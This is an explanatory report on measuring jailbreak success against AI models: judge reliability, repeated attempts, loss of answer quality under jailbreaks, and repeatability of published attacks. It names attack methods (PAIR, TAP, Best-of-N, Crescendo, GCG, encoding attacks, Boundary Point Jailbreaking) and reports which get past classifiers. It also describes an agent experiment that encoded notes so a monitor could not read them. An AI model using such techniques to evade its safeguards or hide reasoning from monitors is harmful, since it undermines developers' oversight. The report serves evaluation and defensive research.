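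Models may seem safer in biology partly because the automated judge missed successful attacks. In a comparison with human labels on 600 answers, the judge seldom counted a failed attack as a success, but it missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all the biology requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate can't have been that high for every attack, because ten of the expert's combinations met the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not change the ranking of the models, but this does not settle how much safer biology is than the other fields.

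None of those ten biological jailbreaks worked reliably on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. In August, the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Grok 4.5 last and Fable 5 first.

### What it means that a model held

None of the 1,500 combinations broke Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not prove they are unbreakable. The estimate of more than $14,200 comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If none of n random attempts succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 combinations the limit is 0.3%, so an attacker choosing at random would need more than 330 tries on average, though a lucky one might need only a few.

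This minimum price depends on the size of the test. If the team had tried 2,000 combinations without success, the minimum would have roughly doubled without any change to the models. The minimum is also the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Fable 5 in every field, so it can't show which of them is harder to break.

The estimate also applies only to attacks of this kind. The team left out methods that adapt to a model's answers, which can work better against well-defended models but cost more to run. Franco's adaptive attack on Fable 5, for example, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, far below the 75% needed for a universal jailbreak. A model can therefore resist universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test and still give some harmful answers.

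In the first half of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that the model carried out as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29 and found no universal jailbreak in any field. The updates may have stopped the institute's attack by then, or FAR.AI's fixed combinations may have missed a weakness that the institute's experts had found.

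Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies reported in 2025 for harmful requests outside biology. OpenAI may have extended its stronger protection to cyberattacks since then. But the two figures may come from different companies' models, and the 10 minutes may not refer to cyberattacks.

Test results can also go out of date within weeks. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, but Anthropic loosened the model's biology classifier on August 6, so the July result for biology no longer describes the current safeguards. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already covers some newer models. For chemical misuse, it reports break rates of 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices.

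### Skill, tools and shared jailbreaks

FAR.AI's prices apply to an attacker who already has its toolkit, and they exclude the cost of the attacker's time. The institute's hours measure expert labor but not computing power or the experts' knowledge of earlier attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes how the institute's testers sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts after it refused a request about a biological weapon. An hour spent running automated prompts is hard to compare with an hour spent writing prompts by hand.

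Better tools also make it harder to compare results from different years. Davies says the UK AI Security Institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. A model that takes 7 hours to break with today's tools might have taken much longer with those of two years ago, so comparisons over time can understate how much safeguards have improved. Automation could also reduce the hours of expert work needed, even if safeguards stay just as strong. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers could allow for such changes by attacking an older model again with their current tools, if the developer still offers it.

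The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but a novice who can copy a published jailbreak doesn't have to develop one. The time it takes to find a jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to how easily others can use it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade jailbreaks by what they enable a user to do, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. A jailbreak that took experts 7 hours to find could rank as very easy to deploy if anyone can paste it into a chat.

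## Whether a jailbreak works more than once

A jailbreak that worked once may fail the next time someone uses it, because chat models choose their words partly at random. If a model also judges whether the jailbreak worked, it can score the same answer differently each time. Many tests send each prompt only once or stop at the first success, and neither method shows how often the jailbreak would work again.

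### Two sources of chance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one by a random draw. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At zero the model should always pick the most likely token, and at 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. An early draw can matter a lot because the model continues from what it has already written, so an answer that begins with an apology usually turns into a refusal.

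A model used as a judge produces its verdict in the same way. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives the example of ten answers, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. If the judge calls a borderline answer harmful half the time, one round of scoring the same ten answers can produce an attack success rate (ASR) anywhere from 70% to 100%.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness. Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5's answers were identical 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran each prompt five times at zero on two small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware's calculations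 probably caused this variation. Most variation at temperature zero changes the wording of an answer, not whether the model refuses.

### Ten verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter way to count successes, which they call Consistency for Attack Success (CAS). The judge gives k verdicts on a jailbreak, each recorded as 1 for harmful or 0 for safe, and the verdicts are multiplied:

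CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

A single 0 makes the product 0, so a jailbreak counts as a success only if all k verdicts are "harmful". The ASR is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1. With k = 1, this is the ordinary ASR.

The team tested four automated attacks on five open-weight models from Meta, Google and IBM, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attacks were PAIR; TAP; Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered versions of a request; and Crescendo, which works up to the request over several turns. Two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, served as judges.

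Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks ranked in the same order, so a single verdict was enough to show which attack worked best but not how well it worked.

The judge's temperature had an even larger effect. With ten verdicts required, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Crescendo's ASR from 86% to 32%. This is the opposite of the effect described in the paper's introduction, where a higher judge temperature "inflates" the ASR.

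When the judge ran at temperature zero, the attack success rate was the same for one verdict as for ten. This suggests that the judge scored the same answer ten times. Ten new answers would have varied, and some of the jailbreaks would have failed even with a perfectly consistent judge. The fall of 12 to 24 points therefore measures noise in the judge, not how often a jailbreak fails when someone tries it again, which is the problem the paper opens with.

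The stricter count is also not necessarily more accurate. If the judge labels a truly harmful answer as harmful 95% of the time, that answer would get ten harmful verdicts in a row only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the rule would often reject a real success. A majority vote would nearly always accept it. A few borderline answers are also enough to explain the size of the fall in ASR. In the example with three borderline answers in ten, the expected ASR is 85% with one verdict and 70% with ten.

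The exact figures are uncertain because the test was probably small. The main text mentions 10 prompts, but the appendix gives 1,000. Nearly all the reported percentages are even numbers, which fits 10 prompts with five runs each. The direction of the change is clear, since an answer that passes ten verdicts has also passed the first. However, the models had relatively weak safety training, and the team could not say whether closed models such as Claude would give similar results.

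Noise also affects which jailbreaks a study tests. An automated attack usually keeps a prompt as soon as the judge calls one answer harmful, so it keeps some prompts that succeeded only by chance. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts during the search instead of one, the final attack success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 12 to 30 points higher. Two studies of the same attack could therefore get very different success rates because of this setting, without either study reporting it.

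### Ten answers to the same prompt

Testers have to generate new answers to measure the randomness of the model itself. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 types of jailbreak to each of 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to every resulting prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

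For most prompts, all ten answers got the same score. But about a quarter of the prompts had a gap of 0.75 or more between their highest and lowest scores, and nearly one in five had at least one answer that scored 0 and at least one that scored 1. A tester who collected only one answer to a prompt in that last group could have reported either a complete failure or a complete success.

Some of this variation may come from the judge, which was also a model. But inconsistent scoring of borderline answers would rarely move a score from one end of the scale to the other, so most of the largest gaps probably reflect real differences between answers.

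Angell and colleagues summarize the ten scores in two ways. The average, which they call the strength of a jailbreak, shows what a user can expect from one attempt. The highest score shows the model's worst response in ten attempts. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one full answer has a strength of only 0.1 but a highest score of 1, the maximum.

Larsen tried to separate the two kinds of noise, using 876 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Four small open-weight models answered each request 20 times, at four temperatures, and a judge labeled the answers as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. The share was lower when the temperature stayed fixed, at 5% to 12% for temperature 0 and 13% to 24% for temperature 1.

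Part of this was noise in the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. This happened in 0.4% of pairs of identical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. These rates may understate the noise, because identical answers are mostly standard refusals, which are easy to label. When Larsen kept only answers on which two different judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 27% to 18%. This filter may also have removed some real variation, so the drop isn't an exact measure of judge noise.

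Stability depended strongly on the topic. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. Almost 90% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that models answer less consistently where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. A test with many borderline requests will therefore be harder to reproduce than one with only clearly harmful requests, even on the same model.

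### Judges that are consistently wrong

A judge can also give the same wrong verdict every time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and compared three judges. The first checked each answer against a list of typical refusal phrases and counted it as a success if it contained none of them. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a larger model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The table shows the results for three of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

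| Attack | Keyword list | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack was the best of the eight according to the keyword list and the worst according to the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, so it counted as a success under the keyword list, although it gave the user nothing new.

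The classifier was much more lenient than the model judge on translation and much stricter on the other two attacks, so no fixed correction could convert one judge's ASRs into another's. The 2.7% figure may also be inexact, because the team had not checked the model judge against human labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compares automated judges with human labelers. The team ran several attacks on four open-weight models, and people labeled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The labelers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. They assessed whether the model had complied, not whether its information was correct, so false instructions could still count as harmful.

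The team then tested four other judges on a selection of answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They may do better on ordinary answers, because the team labeled only flagged answers and so left out most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest to judge. But an attack's success rate depends on the difficult answers that remained.

Using more judges does not correct mistakes that the judges share. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Franco's rule for the Claude models, which required four votes out of five, protects against the noise of a single judge but not against a mistake that all five make. To find shared mistakes, testers need people to check a sample of the answers.

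### False alarms add up

A judge's errors matter more when an attack gets many attempts, because a single false alarm counts as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If a model gives 100 harmless answers to a request, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would therefore appear to fail on most requests.

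Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old Meta model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. With one attempt per request, none succeeded according to any of the three judges. After 100 attempts, the keyword list counted a success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and the model judge for 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

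Repetition therefore had a real and large effect, as the model eventually gave a harmful answer to about 40% to 50% of the requests. Scoring with the keyword list roughly doubled that figure. With only 50 requests, the difference between 42% and 50% is too small to show whether the model judge was also too lenient.

The same problem affects Best-of-N, which may try thousands of versions of a request. Schwinn and colleagues correct for false alarms by multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. For example, an attack with an ASR of 80% and a precision of 25% has a corrected ASR of 20%. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

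### At least once or every time

If a jailbreak has the same chance p of working on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, two simple formulas describe what happens over n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of success every time = pⁿ

| Chance per attempt | At least once in 10 | All 10 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
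| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% | 82% |

A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. A study could accurately report either figure as the prompt's attack success rate (ASR), depending on which outcome it counts as a success.

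These formulas apply to a single request. An average over many requests can be misleading because some requests are harder than others. If an attack with an ASR of 30% always works on the same 30 requests out of 100 and never on the rest, trying each request ten times still gives 30%. If each attempt has a 30% chance of working on any request, about 97% of requests will succeed at least once in ten attempts.

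Real results usually lie in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the figures would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The actual rate for 100 attempts was much lower, probably because some of the attacks had very little chance of ever working.

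Predictions can also be too low. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts per request on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the letters in the request. They estimated each request's chance of success from those attempts and used the formula to predict the result of 1,000 attempts. The prediction was 77%, but the measured rate was 93%.

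The main problem with the simple method is that it predicts that requests with no success in the first 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with a true chance of 0.2% per attempt has an 82% probability of showing no success in 100 attempts, but an 86% probability of at least one in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues therefore estimate how the chances are spread across all the requests, including very small ones. For large numbers of attempts, their method predicts:

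ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

The number α comes from the spread of successes in the small test, and a higher α means the attack succeeds on the remaining requests in fewer attempts. For example, if an attack has succeeded on 70% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts about 85% after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, this method was off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 12 for the simple method.

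### Which figure matters to whom

A defender needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed at least once in as many attempts as an attacker can make. If a model refuses 99% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. NIST, the US standards agency, concluded from its experiments on hijacking AI agents that testing several attempts may give more realistic results.

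Defenders who look only at the first attempt may also misjudge which attack is more dangerous. In the tests on GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes worked less often at first than prompts from a model trained to write attacks. From about 15 attempts on they worked better, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model's prompts. Some of this lead may be false alarms, because Feng and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier for these figures, one of the judges that did little better than chance in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues.

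Testers who want others to be able to check their results should report how often the jailbreak worked for each request and how many times they tried it. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If five succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. In Larsen's study, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers for 92.5% of requests, and the majority of three answers matched it for 95%.

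A tester who checks whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak also needs several attempts. If the jailbreak used to work half the time, one failure is weak evidence of a fix, but five failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time without one. If it used to work one time in ten, the tester needs 29 failures in a row for similar confidence. Whether a whole published study can be repeated is a separate question, which also depends on details such as the code and model version.

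Testers can find out where the variation comes from by saving every answer and having the judge score each one several times. Differences between scores for the same answer show the judge's noise. New answers to the same prompt show how much the model varies, provided that the judge is consistent. Monteuuis and colleagues want every study to report the number of verdicts required in both the search for a jailbreak and the final test, along with the judge's temperature in the final test. For Best-of-N, they also ask for the judge's temperature during the search.

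Someone using a jailbreak for a long task needs it to work at every step. If failures are random, a jailbreak that works 95% of the time gets through 20 steps only 36% of the time, and a 90% chance of finishing requires about 99.5% per step. A jailbreak that just met FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak would get through 20 requests 0.3% of the time. Even if the jailbreak works every time, the task can still fail, since a model can comply and give a wrong answer.

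These figures assume that one refusal ends the task. If the user can try each step up to ten times, a jailbreak that works half the time has a 98% chance of getting through all 20 steps. Safeguards that react to repeated attempts can therefore stop more long tasks than the refusal rate suggests. An account ban stops the retries, and on Claude Fable 5 a blocked request can send the retries to a different model.

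## The quality of answers obtained through a jailbreak

A model that stops refusing after a jailbreak may still give a wrong or useless answer. Many jailbreaks disguise or rewrite the request, which can make it harder to answer correctly. The loss of quality differs between attacks, models and tasks, so a jailbreak that always gets an answer may get good answers for one task and mostly wrong ones for another.

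A test score mixes compliance and competence if refusals count as wrong answers:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy of those answers

A model that answers half the questions with 80% accuracy scores 40%, the same as a much less capable model that answers all of them with 40% accuracy.

### Scoring usefulness

Many early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't openly refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a score that also measures how useful the answer is:

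score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A judge model records whether the model refused (1) or not (0). It also rates how specific and convincing the answer is on five-point scales, which are converted to a range from 0 to 1. Incoherent text therefore scores 0, the same as a refusal.

To check the method, five people rated 1,361 answers on the same scale. A keyword list that checked only for refusals overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. The 0.01 figure makes StrongREJECT look more accurate than it is, because the published error rates imply that people rated about three quarters of the answers as completely harmless, and those are easy to score. On the rest, StrongREJECT was off by about 0.20. Huang and colleagues also tried it on the 330 answers they used to test other judges, counting each answer as either a success or a failure,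 and it missed about three quarters of the real successes. StrongREJECT may therefore underrate some jailbreaks that a keyword list overrates.

Souly and colleagues used the score to test 37 jailbreaks with 313 forbidden requests. Only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, and most scored far below the success rates in the papers that introduced them. This was partly because newer models refused attacks that had worked on older ones. They also suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, and tested this in two experiments where refusals did not affect the results.

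"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two experiments on whether jailbreaks lower the quality of a model's answers. In the first, researchers applied jailbreaks to forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in protected models tended to produce worse answers.

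An attacker can avoid much of this loss by trying many jailbreaks. When the team took the best of the 37 results for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three protected models. But a real attacker would need to recognize the best answer, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know the subject.

### Questions with known answers

StrongREJECT's judge rates whether an answer is convincing, but a convincing answer can be wrong. Checking instructions for a weapon takes expertise, and outside researchers usually have no unprotected version of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They did this in three ways:

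- They told the model in its system prompt not to answer questions about biology or math.
- They trained the model on examples of refusals to such questions.
- They reworded math problems to be about bombs or drugs, so that the model's existing safety training caused it to refuse.

Rewording a problem could itself confuse a model, so the team also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model solved its harmless version.

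The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost when someone uses a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy through the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The calculation includes only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, originally solved 94% of a set of school math problems. The PAIR jailbreak had a tax of 91%, so the jailbroken model got only about 8% of its answers right.

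| Attack | Model and task | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-instruction in the system prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, biology and school math | none |
| Retraining the model to answer | Llama 3.1 70B, biology and school math | little |
| Many sample dialogues in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, biology and school math | little |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 70B, school math | 91% |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest competition math | over 80% |
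| TAP or translation | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest competition math | over 40% |
| Most damaging attack | Claude 3.5 Haiku, reworded math | 26% |

Some attacks did not reduce the model's accuracy, so the refusal training itself had not destroyed its abilities. An attack's success rate was a poor indicator of the quality of the answers. Sample dialogues got Llama 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions, but those answers were about as accurate as usual. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the reworded math problems, although jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

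A jailbroken model's wrong answers can look careful. In one problem about a smuggler's pay, the model explained its reasoning in detail but made a mistake in an intermediate step and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

The biology and math results are not directly comparable because each biology question had four options, so a model that guessed would still get 25% right. Llama 3.1 70B originally scored 79%, so guessing would produce a tax of only about 68%. A smaller loss in biology therefore doesn't show that the model kept more of its knowledge.

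### Why PAIR can look both good and bad

PAIR was among the most effective attacks in the tests by Souly and colleagues, but Nikolić and colleagues found that it lowered the quality of answers the most. The different tasks may explain this. PAIR's attacker model can drop or change a detail when it rewrites a question, and a single wrong number ruins a math problem. A loosely reworded request for disinformation may still produce text that a judge rates as highly convincing.

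Huang and colleagues saw the same problem when they rescored published attacks. Some methods changed a request so much that the model answered a different question without refusing. Part of the jailbreak tax may therefore come from changes to the question rather than from worse reasoning. To prevent such changes, Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker model in some tests to alter only the text around the question, but they could not rule them out.

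Huang and colleagues also object that math and biology questions may not represent real malicious requests. Applying the exact percentages to other tasks is therefore risky, but the objection doesn't undermine the finding that a model can comply with a request and still fail at the task.

### Stronger attacks

The UK AI Security Institute reports that the answers its universal jailbreaks obtain to forbidden requests are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. *The Jailbreak Tax*, by Nikolić and colleagues, reports large losses in accuracy, but it selects attacks differently. In the institute's comparisons of providers and types of request, its experts keep working until a jailbreak produces accurate answers, whereas *The Jailbreak Tax* tests published attacks unchanged.

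The institute's statement shows only that skilled attackers can avoid the loss of accuracy that jailbreaks can cause, and the institute gives no accuracy figures with it. The institute also warns that its timed comparison of two systems measured compliance, not whether the information was correct or usable by a novice.

Some attacks that get past strong classifiers also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues used difficult multiple-choice science questions to test two attacks that hide both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

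### More capable models

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a larger study with newer models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues). They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five tests, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. The table shows the accuracy of the weakest and strongest models tested, with jailbroken scores averaged over all the attacks. Opus 4.6 ran at its highest reasoning setting.

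| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks encode the request, and stronger models are better at decoding it. Jailbreaks that leave the question readable reduced accuracy by less than 10% on every model stronger than Haiku 4.5.

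Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The two results are compatible because the attacks differed. A capable model can decode a question that is still complete, but it cannot recover a number that an attacker model has deleted. Zhu and colleagues did not test PAIR or TAP, so their results don't show how much accuracy newer models lose under those attacks.

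The average over 28 jailbreaks also doesn't describe what a real attacker would experience, since most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Some complicated encodings still got past them more than half the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The exception to this large loss was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique, which causes the classifier to err without changing the question. On the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers, it avoided a block 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

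This supports the institute's statement, with two reservations. The team measured blocking on 25 harmful requests and accuracy on harmless questions, so it did not directly measure the quality of harmful answers. It also counted an exchange as avoiding the classifier if the model itself refused.

### Reasoning and long tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on tasks that require reasoning. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the difficult science questions, where working through the problem first helps a lot, but by 12.0% on the biosecurity questions, where it hardly helps. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, because they had only five tests and these differed in other ways. The largest loss for Opus 4.6, on DNA cloning, is also imprecise. The normal scores on that test are consistent with a set of 33 questions, which would make each question worth about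 3 percentage points.

The evidence is more divided on agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. *AgentHarm* (2024) reports almost no loss of quality from one simple jailbreak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 82% both on the malicious tasks it didn't refuse and on comparable harmless ones, while GPT-4o scored 84% on the malicious tasks and 90% on the harmless ones. A language model graded some of this work, including subjective points such as whether a phishing email was convincing.

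Zhu and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tried nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The model normally scored 58.6% on a set of biology research tasks, and the jailbreaks lowered this by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%. For the jailbreaks that used encoding, the model had to encode all its notes and its instructions to other agents so that a monitor couldn't read them.

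The agent used the encoding inconsistently, writing between about a quarter and three quarters of its turns in plain text. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much a real attack would reduce an agent's performance. The loss might be larger if the agent used an encoding throughout, or smaller with a jailbreak designed for agents. Still, a jailbreak that preserves accuracy on exam questions may not preserve performance on a long task.

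### Measuring what a model can do

Developers and governments test whether models could help with dangerous tasks if their safeguards failed. A developer can use a version without refusal training, but outside testers may have to jailbreak the public model. If they do, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the jailbreak suppressed it. Someone who tested Opus 4 only through the more damaging of the two attacks would have seen a score of 32.3% and might have concluded that the model knew little about science, although it was capable of 74.2%.

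Jailbreaks can also distort comparisons between models. On the difficult science questions, Opus 4.6 scored 28 points higher than Haiku 4.5 normally, and 48 points higher when both were jailbroken. A tester who saw only the jailbroken scores would greatly overestimate the difference in ability, because the jailbreaks lowered Haiku 4.5's score more.

Testers can check whether a jailbreak changes the quality of answers by trying it on similar but harmless questions and comparing the results with and without it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes such a check on 20 chemistry tasks, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with the jailbreak than with a nearly identical ordinary prompt. The check works only if a jailbreak affects harmful and harmless questions equally. It would miss a safeguard that quietly weakens answers only on restricted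 topics, like the one Anthropic described when it launched Fable 5.

A direct comparison with an unprotected model would be better, and Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to one. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* calls on companies to publish test results from before and after they add safeguards, and treats accuracy and compliance as separate measures. If a company publishes only the results for the protected model, readers can't tell what the model could do after a successful jailbreak.

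Zhu and colleagues advise developers against treating the loss of accuracy as an extra safeguard, since the strongest attack barely reduces accuracy and more capable models lose less of it. The quality of the answers still matters when judging a particular jailbreak. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique gets a lower score for "capability gain" if only some of its outputs work and the user needs expertise to tell which ones.

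A wrong answer does more harm when the user can't detect it. A programmer can run a piece of code and ask again if it fails. Someone who uses a jailbreak because a classifier blocked a harmless medical question may get a less accurate answer than the model would normally give, and have no way to check it.

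## Attempts to repeat published jailbreak results

Other researchers often cannot get the same result from a published jailbreak, even if the original test was sound. The provider may have changed or retired the model, or the report may leave out details needed to repeat the test. A failed repeat is therefore weak evidence against the original study unless the testers can tell what changed.

### Stored prompts that stopped working

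JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, was an early attempt to make jailbreak results repeatable. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) explain in *JailbreakBench* that many researchers had kept their attack prompts secret, and that websites where users collected jailbreaks had gone offline. The benchmark therefore stores each prompt with the model's answer, the judge's verdict and the attack's settings.

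One of the stored attacks, GCG, automatically searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a request. The search needs access to a model's parameters, so the team ran it on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and sent the finished prompts to OpenAI's models. The prompts worked for 47% of 100 harmful requests on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. By the time the team released the prompts, their success rate on GPT models was only about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched its safeguards. GPT-4 was already near that level, so the large fall must have been on GPT-3.5.

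The fall is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 100 requests is about 11 percentage points. It also can't be due to a model name being redirected to a newer version, because the team used a fixed snapshot from November 2023. OpenAI may have changed a filter around the model. Chao and colleagues had also shared their prompts with leading AI companies before publication, which may have contributed to the fall. The 5% figure applies only to the old prompts, not to newly found ones.

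A jailbreak can fail even if the developer has not patched it. A popular jailbreak template failed on every request to both GPT models, and the team thought that OpenAI had probably blocked it. But the template also failed on every request to Llama 2, and Meta could not have patched the copies of that model already in circulation. Llama 2's original safety training was apparently enough to stop the template, and the same could be true of the GPT models.

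The benchmark automatically records the date of each test submitted to its leaderboard. Without dates, success rates of 47% and 5% for the same attack would seem to contradict each other. GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3 70B both agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, and the team chose Llama as its judge partly because OpenAI could change GPT-4.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from papers

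If a study's prompts are not available, other researchers have to rebuild the attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. One agent turned each paper into a plan, another wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. The agents could also read the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the text of the paper for the other eight.

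The team then tested each rebuilt attack with the original study's requests, model, attack settings and judge where possible. The ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Results that were too high cancelled out those that were too low, so the average gap regardless of direction was larger, at 5.7 points. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than 10. The table shows some of the results.

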